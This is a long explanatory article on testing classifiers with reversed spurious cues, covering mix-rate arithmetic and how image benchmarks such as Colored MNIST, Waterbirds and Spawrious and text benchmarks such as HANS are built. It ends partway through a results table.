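# Testing classifiers with reversed spurious cues: how test sets are built and what they reveal

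## What does it mean to reverse a spurious cue at test time?

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled to give each input one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a team trains one to tell happy faces from sad ones, using photographs in which every smiling face has the word HAPPY printed across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. The classifier does very well on new photographs of the same sort. To reverse the cue, the team then tests it on a smiling face marked SAD. Its answer shows whether it relied on the face ("happy") or the word ("sad"). Either could have produced its earlier high score. HappyFaces is a public set of face images marked in this way.

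A reversed-cue test involves running a classifier on many photographs in which the spurious cue is reversed and tallying its answers. The same design works for film reviews, hospital records or any other data a classifier can sort.

### The terms

The *core feature* is the property the team wants the classifier to identify, here the expression. The printed word is a *spurious cue* because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the cue instead of the core feature.

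Whether a cue is spurious depends on what people want the classifier to do. If the team had wanted a program that reads text, the word would be the core feature and the smile would be the spurious cue. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The word predicts the label perfectly in the training photographs, so this definition only makes sense as a claim about cases beyond the training data. Not every use of context is a fault. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, point out that people use context too. They call a cue harmful when it is enough by itself to trigger a label even though the labelled object is not in the picture.

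Two expressions and two words make a *four-cell grid*:

| | Word is HAPPY | Word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling** | aligned | conflict |
| **Not smiling** | conflict | aligned |

In an *aligned example* the cue and the core feature point to the same label, and in a *conflict example* they point to different ones. The share of conflict examples in a dataset is its *mix rate*, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) writes as r. Training data with r = 0 have a *complete correlation*, as in the example above. If a few conflict examples are present, the correlation is *incomplete*, as in Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird photographs in which most but not all waterbirds appear over water. The difference matters because only an incomplete correlation leaves evidence against the shortcut in the training data. Whether relying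 on the word is an error when the correlation is complete is a separate question.

### Keep it, remove it, randomise it, reverse it

A test-set builder can treat the cue in four ways. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied all four to the backgrounds of ordinary photographs. They cut out objects from nine classes, including dogs, vehicles and fish, and put them on new backgrounds.

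Testing a classifier on images that keep the cue can show that it has found a rule that works, but not which one. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on more images of the same kind, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network uses.

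The kept condition is still useful as a baseline. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 96.3% on the original photographs to 89.9%. The cutting and pasting caused this 6.4-point drop, since none of the backgrounds were misleading.

Removing the cue, for example by putting the object on a plain black background, tests whether the classifier can work without it. Success shows that it can, but failure is ambiguous, because the classifier may have needed the original background or may just handle black backgrounds badly, having seen none in training.

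With random backgrounds, the cue carries no information about the label. The same ResNet-50 scored 75.6% there, 14.3 points below its score with matching backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the gap is a fair measure of how much the network depends on the right background. But overall accuracy does not show whether the errors followed the cue. With two classes, a classifier that always follows a random cue is right half the time, the same as one that guesses at random. The stars-and-moons network was right exactly half the time once location was no longer correlated with shape. To distinguish cue-following from guessing, a tester has to score the aligned and conflict examples separately.

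Reversing the cue in every test example makes overall accuracy show whether a classifier uses the core feature, follows the cue or guesses. With two classes, a classifier that uses the core feature scores 100%, a guesser 50% and a cue-follower 0%. Xiao and colleagues reversed the backgrounds by giving every object one from the next class on their list. They also trained a second network on random backgrounds, and it beat the ordinary one by 17.3 points on the test set with random backgrounds and by 22.3 on the reversed set. One would expect a bigger gap under reversal, because with nine classes a random background still matches the object one time in nine, while a reversed background never does.

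Three of the four changes differ only in the mix rate r, the share of examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. When both labels and both words are equally common, the correlation between word and label is 1 − 2r. A kept cue has the same r as the training data, a random cue has r = 0.5 and a correlation of zero, and a fully reversed cue has r = 1 and a correlation of −1. Lynch and colleagues define reversal as a correlation that is positive in training and negative at test. A *reversed test set* is therefore one with r above 0.5, where the cue usually or always points to the wrong label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) varies the same rate in a theoretical setting, where values of 0, ½ and 1 correspond to the error on majority examples, the average error and the error on minority examples. Removal has no mix rate, since no cue is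 left to agree or disagree with the label.

### The arithmetic

Take a classifier that recognises both the expression and the word without error, and let q be the share of conflict examples on which it goes by the word. Aligned examples make up 1 − r of the test set, and it gets all of them right. Conflict examples make up r, and it gets 1 − q of those right. Its accuracy is

(1 − r) + r(1 − q) = 1 − rq.

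| Share of conflict examples labelled by the word (q) | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 97.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 95.5% | 55% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The row for q = 0.9 shows the same classifier tested on different sets of photographs. Depending on the set, it looks excellent (95.5% accuracy), mediocre (55%) or broken (10%).

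This is why an ordinary held-out test hides the failure. The test set is usually a random part of the data, set aside before training, so it has about the same mix rate as the training data. If the training data have no conflict examples, neither does the test set, and the classifier scores 100% whatever the value of q. If 5% of the training data are conflict examples, heavy cue-following lowers the score by four and a half points, which most people would put down to ordinary error. A larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated score.

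Besides flattering the cue-follower, the held-out score can lead a team to pick the wrong classifier. A hypothetical rival that ignores the word entirely but misreads 6% of faces scores 94% on the held-out test at r = 0.05, below the cue-follower's 95.5%. On a fully reversed set, the rival still scores 94%, while the cue-follower scores 10%.

Real classifiers make mistakes in recognising faces and words, so 1 − rq is an idealisation. The general form is (1 − r)a + rc, where a is accuracy on aligned examples and c is accuracy on conflict examples. With either formula, readers need to know r to interpret an accuracy figure from this kind of test.

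### Scores below chance

A classifier that has learned nothing scores about 50% on two equally common labels. A classifier can score well below that only by using information about the labels the wrong way round. In the formula, accuracy falls below 50% only when rq exceeds 0.5, which cannot happen if r is 0.5 or less. A test set with a random cue therefore never produces below-chance accuracy, however heavily the classifier relies on the shortcut.

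In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases and in 2% of test cases. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 14% test accuracy, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85%. Using colour alone would have given 2%, so the classifier did not rely only on colour. If it got nearly all the cases where colour agreed with the label right, it also got about 12% of the remaining cases right.

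Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, also reversed a cue, using the records of real intensive-care patients to predict death in hospital. They added a made-up yes/no entry to each record, which copied the true outcome with some of the values flipped. They flipped none, 10% and 20% of the values in the three training regions, and 90% in the test region. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, which is 0.5 by chance. The model scored about 0.88 without the added entry and 0.31 with it. The score was 0.69 when the flips in training averaged 30%, and 0.87 when they averaged 50%, which made the entry close to useless in training. The damage grew with the reliability of the cue in training, as we would expect if the cue caused it.

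The same experiment shows that a model can score well on a reversed test while still relying on the cue. The researchers trained a model on records from the test region, where the entry was wrong nine times out of ten. It scored 0.96, and they judged that it relied completely on the entry, predicting the opposite of what the entry indicated. A classifier trained on reversed data can use a fully reversed cue as well as a perfect one. A high score on a reversed test set is therefore evidence of reliance on the core feature only if the training data included nothing like that set.

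A score below chance doesn't prove that anyone reversed a cue on purpose either. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows how researchers can reverse one by accident through the way they split their data. Its example is a brain-scanning experiment with two conditions, A and B, in four runs. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. Suppose the scanner reading depends only on the order, with 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second. If the researchers hold out a run in which A came first, they train on three runs, and A came second in two of them. The classifier therefore learns that 20 means A and gets both held-out readings wrong. The same happens whichever run they hold out, so the accuracy is 0%.

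A classifier can also score below chance when no spurious cue is involved. One that always predicts the most common training label scores 0% when examples are held out one at a time from a balanced set, because removing each example makes its label the rarest in the training data. On some datasets, many kinds of classifier score below chance, an effect known as antilearning.

So a tester needs further evidence that the errors are linked to the cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes examples that contain a surface feature but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, and measures how often the classifier gives the associated label. It then compares that rate with the rate on examples without the feature. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, the two rates should be about the same.

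### Why this is not the same as trouble with blur

Classifiers also lose accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar pictures. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as cartoon drawings at test after photographs in training. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but correlate differently with the labels in each.

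To measure correlation shift, they take each value of such a feature and add up how far the label probabilities move between training and test. They weight this sum by how common the value is in the two datasets (the square root of the product of its frequencies), add the weighted sums for all values and halve the total. If each word appears on half of the marked faces in both datasets and always matches the label in training, then given the word HAPPY, the probability of "happy" falls from 1 to 1 − r and that of "sad" rises from 0 to r, a total change of 2r. The weight is one half and the other word contributes the same amount, so the correlation shift is r, the mix rate of the test set. Diversity shift is zero for the words, because the classifier has seen both many times in training.

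Reversing a cue also produces different errors from blurring an image. Blur destroys information, so the classifier's answers drift towards guessing. In a reversed test the face is sharp and the word is legible, but the classifier can be confidently wrong in a direction the tester could have predicted. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that an unfamiliar style may lower accuracy even if the model doesn't rely on a particular spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe the result of shortcuts as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction", which seems right, because the network has learned a rule that generalises well but follows the wrong property.

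Experiments provide evidence that these are separate problems. Ye and colleagues compared sixteen training methods on both kinds of dataset, and most of the methods designed to beat ordinary training did so on at most one kind. The distinction is less clear outside controlled experiments. ImageNet-V2 is a re-collected version of a standard photograph test, and people can hardly tell the two apart, yet the same researchers estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them. An object pasted onto a conflicting background also looks a little odd, as the 6.4 points lost to pasting show.

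### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning did. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do sums, was reading his questioners' posture. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, and lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. In machine learning, versions of the problem went by several names, including "dataset bias" and the "tank legend", a probably untrue story about a network that sorted photographs of tanks by the weather. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues made reversal a standard test with Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases under the name *shortcut learning* and argued that testing on systematically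 different data should become routine. Newer models still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested fifteen large models that take both images and text on 124 spurious patterns, and even the best of them frequently relied on the cue.

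## How are image tests built so that the cue and the object disagree?

Ordinary photographs rarely supply enough conflict examples for a test, because a classifier tends to rely on a cue only when the cue usually agrees with the label. Most test builders therefore make their own, by printing a word on a face, colouring a digit, pasting a bird onto a forest, giving a cat the texture of elephant skin or asking an image generator for a bulldog in the snow. The results range from crude to nearly photographic, and every method leaves its own artefacts.

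### Printing words on photographs

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, Aligned AI's announcement of the 2022 HappyFaces benchmark, describes three sets of images. The labelled set contains only the two aligned cells, so the cue always matches the label. The unlabelled set contains all four cells at a variable mix rate. The validation set has equal numbers from each cell, which gives a mix rate of 50%. Aligned AI also kept back a hidden test set of similar make-up.

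A tester can run a plain reversed-cue test with these images by training a classifier on the labelled set and scoring it on the conflict half of the validation set. Aligned AI thought an ordinary network might well classify the images by the word, since print is more prominent than a smile, but it gave no score for this test in its announcement. The published figures come from a harder challenge in which a method must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. The best result was 92.5%, with a mix rate of 10% in the unlabelled images.

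Printing a word on the image gives the builder exact control over the cue, because the same face can carry either word and two images can differ only in that word. But the word and the smile are in different parts of the picture. One reader of the announcement asked what would stop people from cropping the image and training on the lower part for the word and the upper part for the face. This requires already knowing what the cue is, and few real cues are so easy to crop out.

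### Colouring digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) builds Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. It labels digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flips a random quarter of the labels. It colours each digit red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swaps the colour for 20% of digits in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set.

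The flipped labels have a purpose. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a classifier that ignores colour can reach only 75%, as *Fishr* (2021) points out, while one that goes by colour is right in 80% or 90% of training cases. In HappyFaces the word and the smile fit the training labels equally well. Here the cue fits them better than the core feature does, so any learner that simply minimises its training errors will prefer colour. The rest of the arithmetic follows from the same steps:

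| | Colour matches the label | Colour and digit conflict | Colour is right when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 80% | 35% | 57% |
| Second training set | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Test set | 10% | 70% | 4% |

About a third of the training images are conflict examples, far more than in most tests of this kind. They don't help the learner, because the flipped labels mean that colour matches the label more often than shape does, even in these images.

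Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network, given grey versions of the digits, scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% ceiling. The second result shows that the network could learn the shapes from these images and that colour had interfered.

We can also use the 17.1% accuracy to estimate how heavily the network relied on colour. If a classifier reads both features without error and follows colour on a fraction q of the examples where the two conflict, its test accuracy is 0.75 − 0.65q. A classifier that always follows colour scores 10%, and 17.1% corresponds to a q of about 0.89.

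There are two training sets because the paper's proposed training method looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in both. The method reached 66.9% on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later swapped the roles, making colour the reliable feature and the digit the misleading one. The two problems are identical in theory, so any difference in the results must come from how the network handles colour and shape. The method's weaknesses showed more clearly in the swapped version. A test builder can make the same kind of swap to find out whether a network prefers one feature to another.

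Lynch and colleagues call Colored MNIST over-simplistic because a flat colour does not resemble the complicated backgrounds of real photographs. The same criticism applies to tests that join an MNIST digit to a small photograph from another collection.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing collections, one of bird photographs with each bird outlined and one of photographs of places. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background.

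The paper gives the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest cell. The other sizes follow approximately from the 95% rule:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | about 1,060 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | about 180 | about 3,500 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background. If the builders had also used the 95% split here, the rare combinations of bird and background would have had too few images for a reliable score. They could balance the combinations only because they were making the images themselves.

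A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It had fitted every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised some of them without learning what they had in common. The average is high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate among them lowers the average by half a percentage point.

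Other researchers average differently, which makes scores hard to compare. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, counted every test image equally. They reported 87.6% test accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with 65.0% in the worst cell. Their average is about ten points lower than Sagawa and colleagues', while their worst-cell accuracy is slightly higher. If their network got 98% in both aligned cells, and waterbirds are as common in the test set as in training, it must have classified about 81% of the landbirds on water correctly. Sagawa and colleagues' weights would then turn the four cell accuracies into an average of 97%, so nearly all of the ten-point difference would come from the averaging.

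The worst-group score also depends on how long the network trains, which can change it by fifty points. After a single pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group. A Waterbirds score quoted for "a ResNet-50" is therefore incomplete without the length of training.

Some of the labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled "waterbird" should be landbirds. If a network correctly classifies one of them as a landbird in front of a forest, the test counts it as an error in the smallest cell, waterbirds on land, where each error lowers accuracy the most. The paper therefore also reports results with corrected labels.

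Sagawa and colleagues made a second test without pasting, by sorting existing photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the core feature and sex as the cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on the worst combination of hair colour and sex. Sorting avoids the cut edges that pasting leaves, but the builder can't make more photographs of a rare combination, and the combinations may differ in ways that nobody has recorded. CounterAnimal, a later test, sorts photographs of wild animals in a similar way.

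The Backgrounds Challenge of Xiao and colleagues also needed cut-outs, but ImageNet, the large photograph collection they started from, has no object outlines. It does have boxes around many objects, so the researchers used a program called GrabCut to separate each boxed object from its surroundings automatically. They then checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of the old background. To make an empty background, they tiled the picture with the largest strip outside the box. They avoided software that fills holes with plausible content, because it may have learned that insects belong on flowers and might paint an insect back into a picture of a flower.

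The networks learned from ordinary photographs, so nobody set the correlation between background and object in the training data. Xiao and colleagues measured its strength by training networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine classes.

The ResNet-50 that scored 75.6% with random backgrounds scored 71.2% when every background came from the next class on the list. Part of this drop occurs because some random backgrounds happen to match the object's class; without them, the first score would be about 73.8%. The other 2.6 points presumably reflect how the list paired the classes, so a builder who reverses a cue among many classes should try more than one pairing.

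Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Because one such background is enough for an object to count, the network could still get most objects right on an average mismatched background. Even the most misleading insect backgrounds fooled the network on at most 52% of the other objects.

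Pasting can control which background appears with each class, but it can leave other cues in the image. A network trained on objects with backgrounds from the next class scored 78.1% on new images of that kind but only 48.5% on images with matching backgrounds, so it had learned to use the reversed cue. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a background, still scored about 23% on images with the object removed. The hole kept the shape of the object's bounding box, and the size of the box is a clue to the object's class.

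### Putting one object's texture on another's shape

In the tests above, the cue lies beside the object or is a flat colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead made the object's own shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Their best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

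The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For bottles and other man-made things, the texture was a picture crowded with many of the same object. Before combining objects with textures, they checked that four standard networks recognised every picture, and replaced any that failed. Without this check, a network that seemed to ignore a texture might just have failed to recognise it.

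They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, because these contain no conflict. The networks had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, where an elephant's shape nearly always appears with an elephant's skin.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither property and told them there was "no right or wrong answer". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these are the shares that matched the shape:

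| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Separate groups of viewers were told to go by either shape or texture. The shape group answered almost exactly like the first group, which suggests that people use shape by default. The texture group still often chose the shape. The networks' preference was easier to change. After training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, a ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference came largely from the training data rather than the network's design.

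The percentages leave out answers that matched neither property, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. They also tried a simpler method, filling an object's silhouette with a texture. This produces a sharp outline but loses the lines inside the object, such as the edge of a wing against a body.

### Generating images from text prompts

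Pasted and repainted pictures often look slightly wrong. To avoid this, Lynch and colleagues built the Spawrious dataset from whole scenes generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Each description has slots for the dog's breed, fur and pose, the place, and the time of day, so a builder can change the place and leave the rest of the description the same. A second program wrote a caption for each picture, and the researchers kept only pictures whose captions contained key words such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images of four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, Labrador and corgi) in six places.

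In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background in training. In the easy set, for example, bulldogs appear in the desert and Labradors on dirt. In one training group, 97% of each breed appear on their own background, and in the other, 87% do. The remaining dogs of all four breeds appear on a beach. At test, every breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the Labradors are in the desert. Because all the breeds share the beach, those images give the network some training in telling the dogs apart without the cue. They are not conflict examples, though, since no training image shows a breed on another breed's background.

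The *many-to-many* version ties a pair of breeds to a pair of places. In the hard set's training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while Labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. In the test images, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. During training, the background therefore identifies only the pair, and the network must use the dog's appearance to choose the breed within it. A classifier that picks the pair by background and the breed by the dog will do very well in training and get every test image wrong.

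Both networks that Lynch and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the reversed sets than on images like those in training, where every method scored 98 or 99%:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| One-to-one, ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Many-to-many, ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

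All these scores are far above zero, so the networks were using the dogs as well as the backgrounds. Still, the errors tended to follow the cue. In the hard one-to-one set, the most common mistake was calling a dachshund in the snow a Labrador, the breed shown in snow during training.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by trial and error. For each version, they tried 20 random arrangements of breeds and places and sorted them by how well an ordinary classifier did. They don't explain why some arrangements are harder than others. For the larger network, the medium many-to-many set was harder than the hard one. This may be partly because the researchers chose their training settings on the hard set and reused them on the medium one.

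Labels are less certain for generated pictures than for pasted ones. In Waterbirds, each bird's species is known from the original collection, while in Spawrious each dog's breed is known only from the prompt. A caption containing the word "dog" confirms that the picture shows a dog, but not that the dog is a corgi. The generator may also introduce patterns of its own, such as thicker coats on dogs in snow. Xiao and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by not letting software fill the holes in their images.

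### A recipe for a small text-on-face test

One person can build a useful test of a smile classifier in a few days. The design below broadly follows HappyFaces and takes its checks from the other tests. The cell sizes are a matter of judgement, but the margins of error are calculated from them.

CelebA, the celebrity collection that Sagawa and colleagues sorted by hair colour, has about 202,000 pictures of more than 10,000 people, according to *Altering Facial Expression Based on Textual Emotion* (2021). Each picture has 40 yes-or-no annotations, including one for whether the person is smiling. Many of the smiles are faint. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) describes an automatic and a manual way to remove the doubtful pictures. The automatic method trains five classifiers on different samples and keeps a picture only if all five are confident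 and agree with the annotation. In the manual method, a person keeps big grins and clearly unsmiling faces and discards any picture they are unsure about. The automatic method is good enough for training images, but the manual method is better for test images because the automatic one keeps faces that are easy for classifiers.

CelebA has about twenty pictures per person, so a random split by picture would put most of the celebrities in both training and test data. A network could then recognise someone it had seen in training under the word HAPPY, and the score would partly measure how well it had memorised faces. The solution is to first assign each person, with all of their pictures, to training, validation or test. The test set should then use only one picture of each person.

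Two smaller collections make this easier. *Can we truly transfer an actor's genuine happiness to avatars?* (2023) describes the FEI set, which has 200 people, each photographed once with a neutral face and once smiling. Every person can therefore appear in all four cells, so identity doesn't predict the label. Reserving 100 people for the test gives 100 images per cell but leaves only 200 photographs for training, which is probably enough only for fine-tuning. According to *Intercategorical Label Interpolation for Emotional Face Generation with Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), the FACES set has 2,052 pictures of 171 people in the same grey shirt against the same background. It includes sad faces as well as neutral ones, which matters if the classifier is meant to detect sadness, because an unsmiling face isn't necessarily sad.

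**Filling the cells.** With CelebA, these numbers are manageable:

| | Smiling, HAPPY | Not smiling, SAD | Smiling, SAD | Not smiling, HAPPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, complete correlation | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Training, incomplete correlation | 1,900 | 1,900 | 100 | 100 |
| Test | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The 800 test images show only 400 people, 200 smiling and 200 not, because each photograph appears twice, once with each word. If the classifier's answer changes between the two versions, the word must have caused the change. The 95% margin of error is at most 7 percentage points for each cell of 200 images and at most 5 points for the 400 conflict examples together. With 50 images per cell, it would be 14 points, too wide to distinguish a classifier that follows the word half the time from one that follows it a third of the time.

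The smiling and unsmiling groups should contain similar numbers of men and women, and of young and old people. Otherwise the test contains a second, unintended cue.

Printing the words in six or eight fonts, three sizes and two or three colours, with a contrasting outline, gives enough variety to stop a network from relying on one pattern of pixels. For each photograph, the builder chooses these settings at random, regardless of the expression, and uses the same settings whether the word is HAPPY or SAD. HAPPY is longer than SAD, so a network could tell the words apart by their width. Stretching both to the same width fixes this, as does replacing SAD with a five-letter word such as UPSET.

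The word's position should also vary between the top, bottom and sides of the picture, so that no single crop removes it, but it must never cover the mouth. CelebA gives the coordinates of the main facial features, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) used them to mark the region around the mouth that a smile classifier should use. The same coordinates can help keep the word off the mouth. Training and test images should share the same fonts and positions, because if the test images had new ones, errors could come from the unfamiliar look as well as the reversed cue.

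**Checking that people can read both the face and the word.** One group of viewers answers "Is this person smiling?" and a different group answers "Which word is printed here?" Three viewers per question are enough for a small test. If two of the three get either answer wrong for either version of a photograph, both versions are removed so that the cells stay equal in size. No viewer should see the same face twice, so each viewer sees 400 images. At the pace Geirhos and colleagues used, 2.2 seconds per image, that takes about fifteen minutes. Their time limit is needed only for comparing people with networks, so viewers who are just checking whether images are readable can take as long as they like.

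**Checking that the network can recognise a smile.** The builder also trains the same network on the same photographs without any words, as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they removed the colour from their digits. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, a smile classifier trained on CelebA reached 92% accuracy, and clear grins should be easier to classify than the full collection. If the network scores well below 92% on the wordless photographs, low accuracy on the conflict examples may only mean that it never learned to recognise a smile.

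## How are text tests built so that surface wording and meaning disagree?

Changing a sentence's wording can also change its meaning, and most methods for building text tests are designed to deal with this problem. Swapping two words can leave the meaning intact, reverse it or destroy it, and the test builder has to know which before labelling the result. In a photograph, a printed word and a smile occupy different pixels, so the builder can change one without affecting the other.

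### A grid for coherent sentences

Suppose a team wants a classifier that tells coherent sentences from incoherent ones. In the training data, no coherent sentence uses a word twice and every incoherent sentence does. Coherence is the core feature and repetition is the spurious cue:

| | No repeated word | Repeated word |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | She locked the door and walked home. (aligned) | She walked from door to door alone. (conflict) |
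| **Incoherent** | Home the and she walked door locked. (conflict) | Door alone from to she door walked. (aligned) |

The classifier trains on sentences from the aligned cells and is tested on sentences from the conflict cells. If it has learned that repetition means incoherence, it will reject "She walked from door to door alone" and accept "Home the and she walked door locked". Each incoherent sentence is a shuffle of the coherent one above it, and all four have seven words, so the classifier can't use length to tell them apart.

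Sentence length can become a confound even in this small grid. Ordinary English often repeats words like "the", so coherent sentences without any repetition tend to be short. The team has to either match sentence lengths or count only repeated nouns and verbs as repetition.

The grid is an illustration, not a published experiment, but related work suggests a possible problem. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) tested classifiers based on BERT, a language model commonly fine-tuned for such tasks. These classifiers gave confident answers to incoherent inputs, and versions trained on shuffled sentences did nearly as well as the best ordinary ones. The classifiers could recognise invalid inputs when trained to do so. The team should therefore check that its classifier can learn to recognise coherence when repetition doesn't help.

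A test that uses repetition as the reversed cue should also check that the classifier can detect repetition, because a classifier that can't detect it could pass for that reason alone. In *Energy-Based Constraint Networks*, Shinde (2026) trained a small network on top of BERT to detect damaged paragraphs. It was right 87% of the time on nine kinds of damage that were not in its training data, but only 44% of the time on verbatim repetition, which is no better than guessing.

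### Filling templates

The best-known text test of this kind concerns *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, has three labels: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI predict entailment when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Among MNLI pairs with this overlap, 2,158 fit the shortcut and 261 contradict it, a mix rate of 11%. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about missing negations while keeping the first.

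Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of the shortcut, from broad to narrow:

| The second sentence supposedly follows if it reuses | A pair where this fails |
|---|---|
| only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

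Each of the three versions has ten templates, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. In the simplest of the misleading templates, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. The researchers filled every template 1,000 times, which made 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. Because the template determines the label, nobody had to judge the pairs one by one.

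Templates also let a builder rule out other explanations for a classifier's answers. McCoy and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, since a classifier could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it to another sentence. Some examples depend on a verb's grammar. For instance, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't imply that the doctor believed the lawyer. For these examples, they chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

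They trained four models on MNLI. These are historical scores, since all four models are long out of date:

| | MNLI test | HANS, aligned | Conflict: words | Conflict: run | Conflict: clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
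| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

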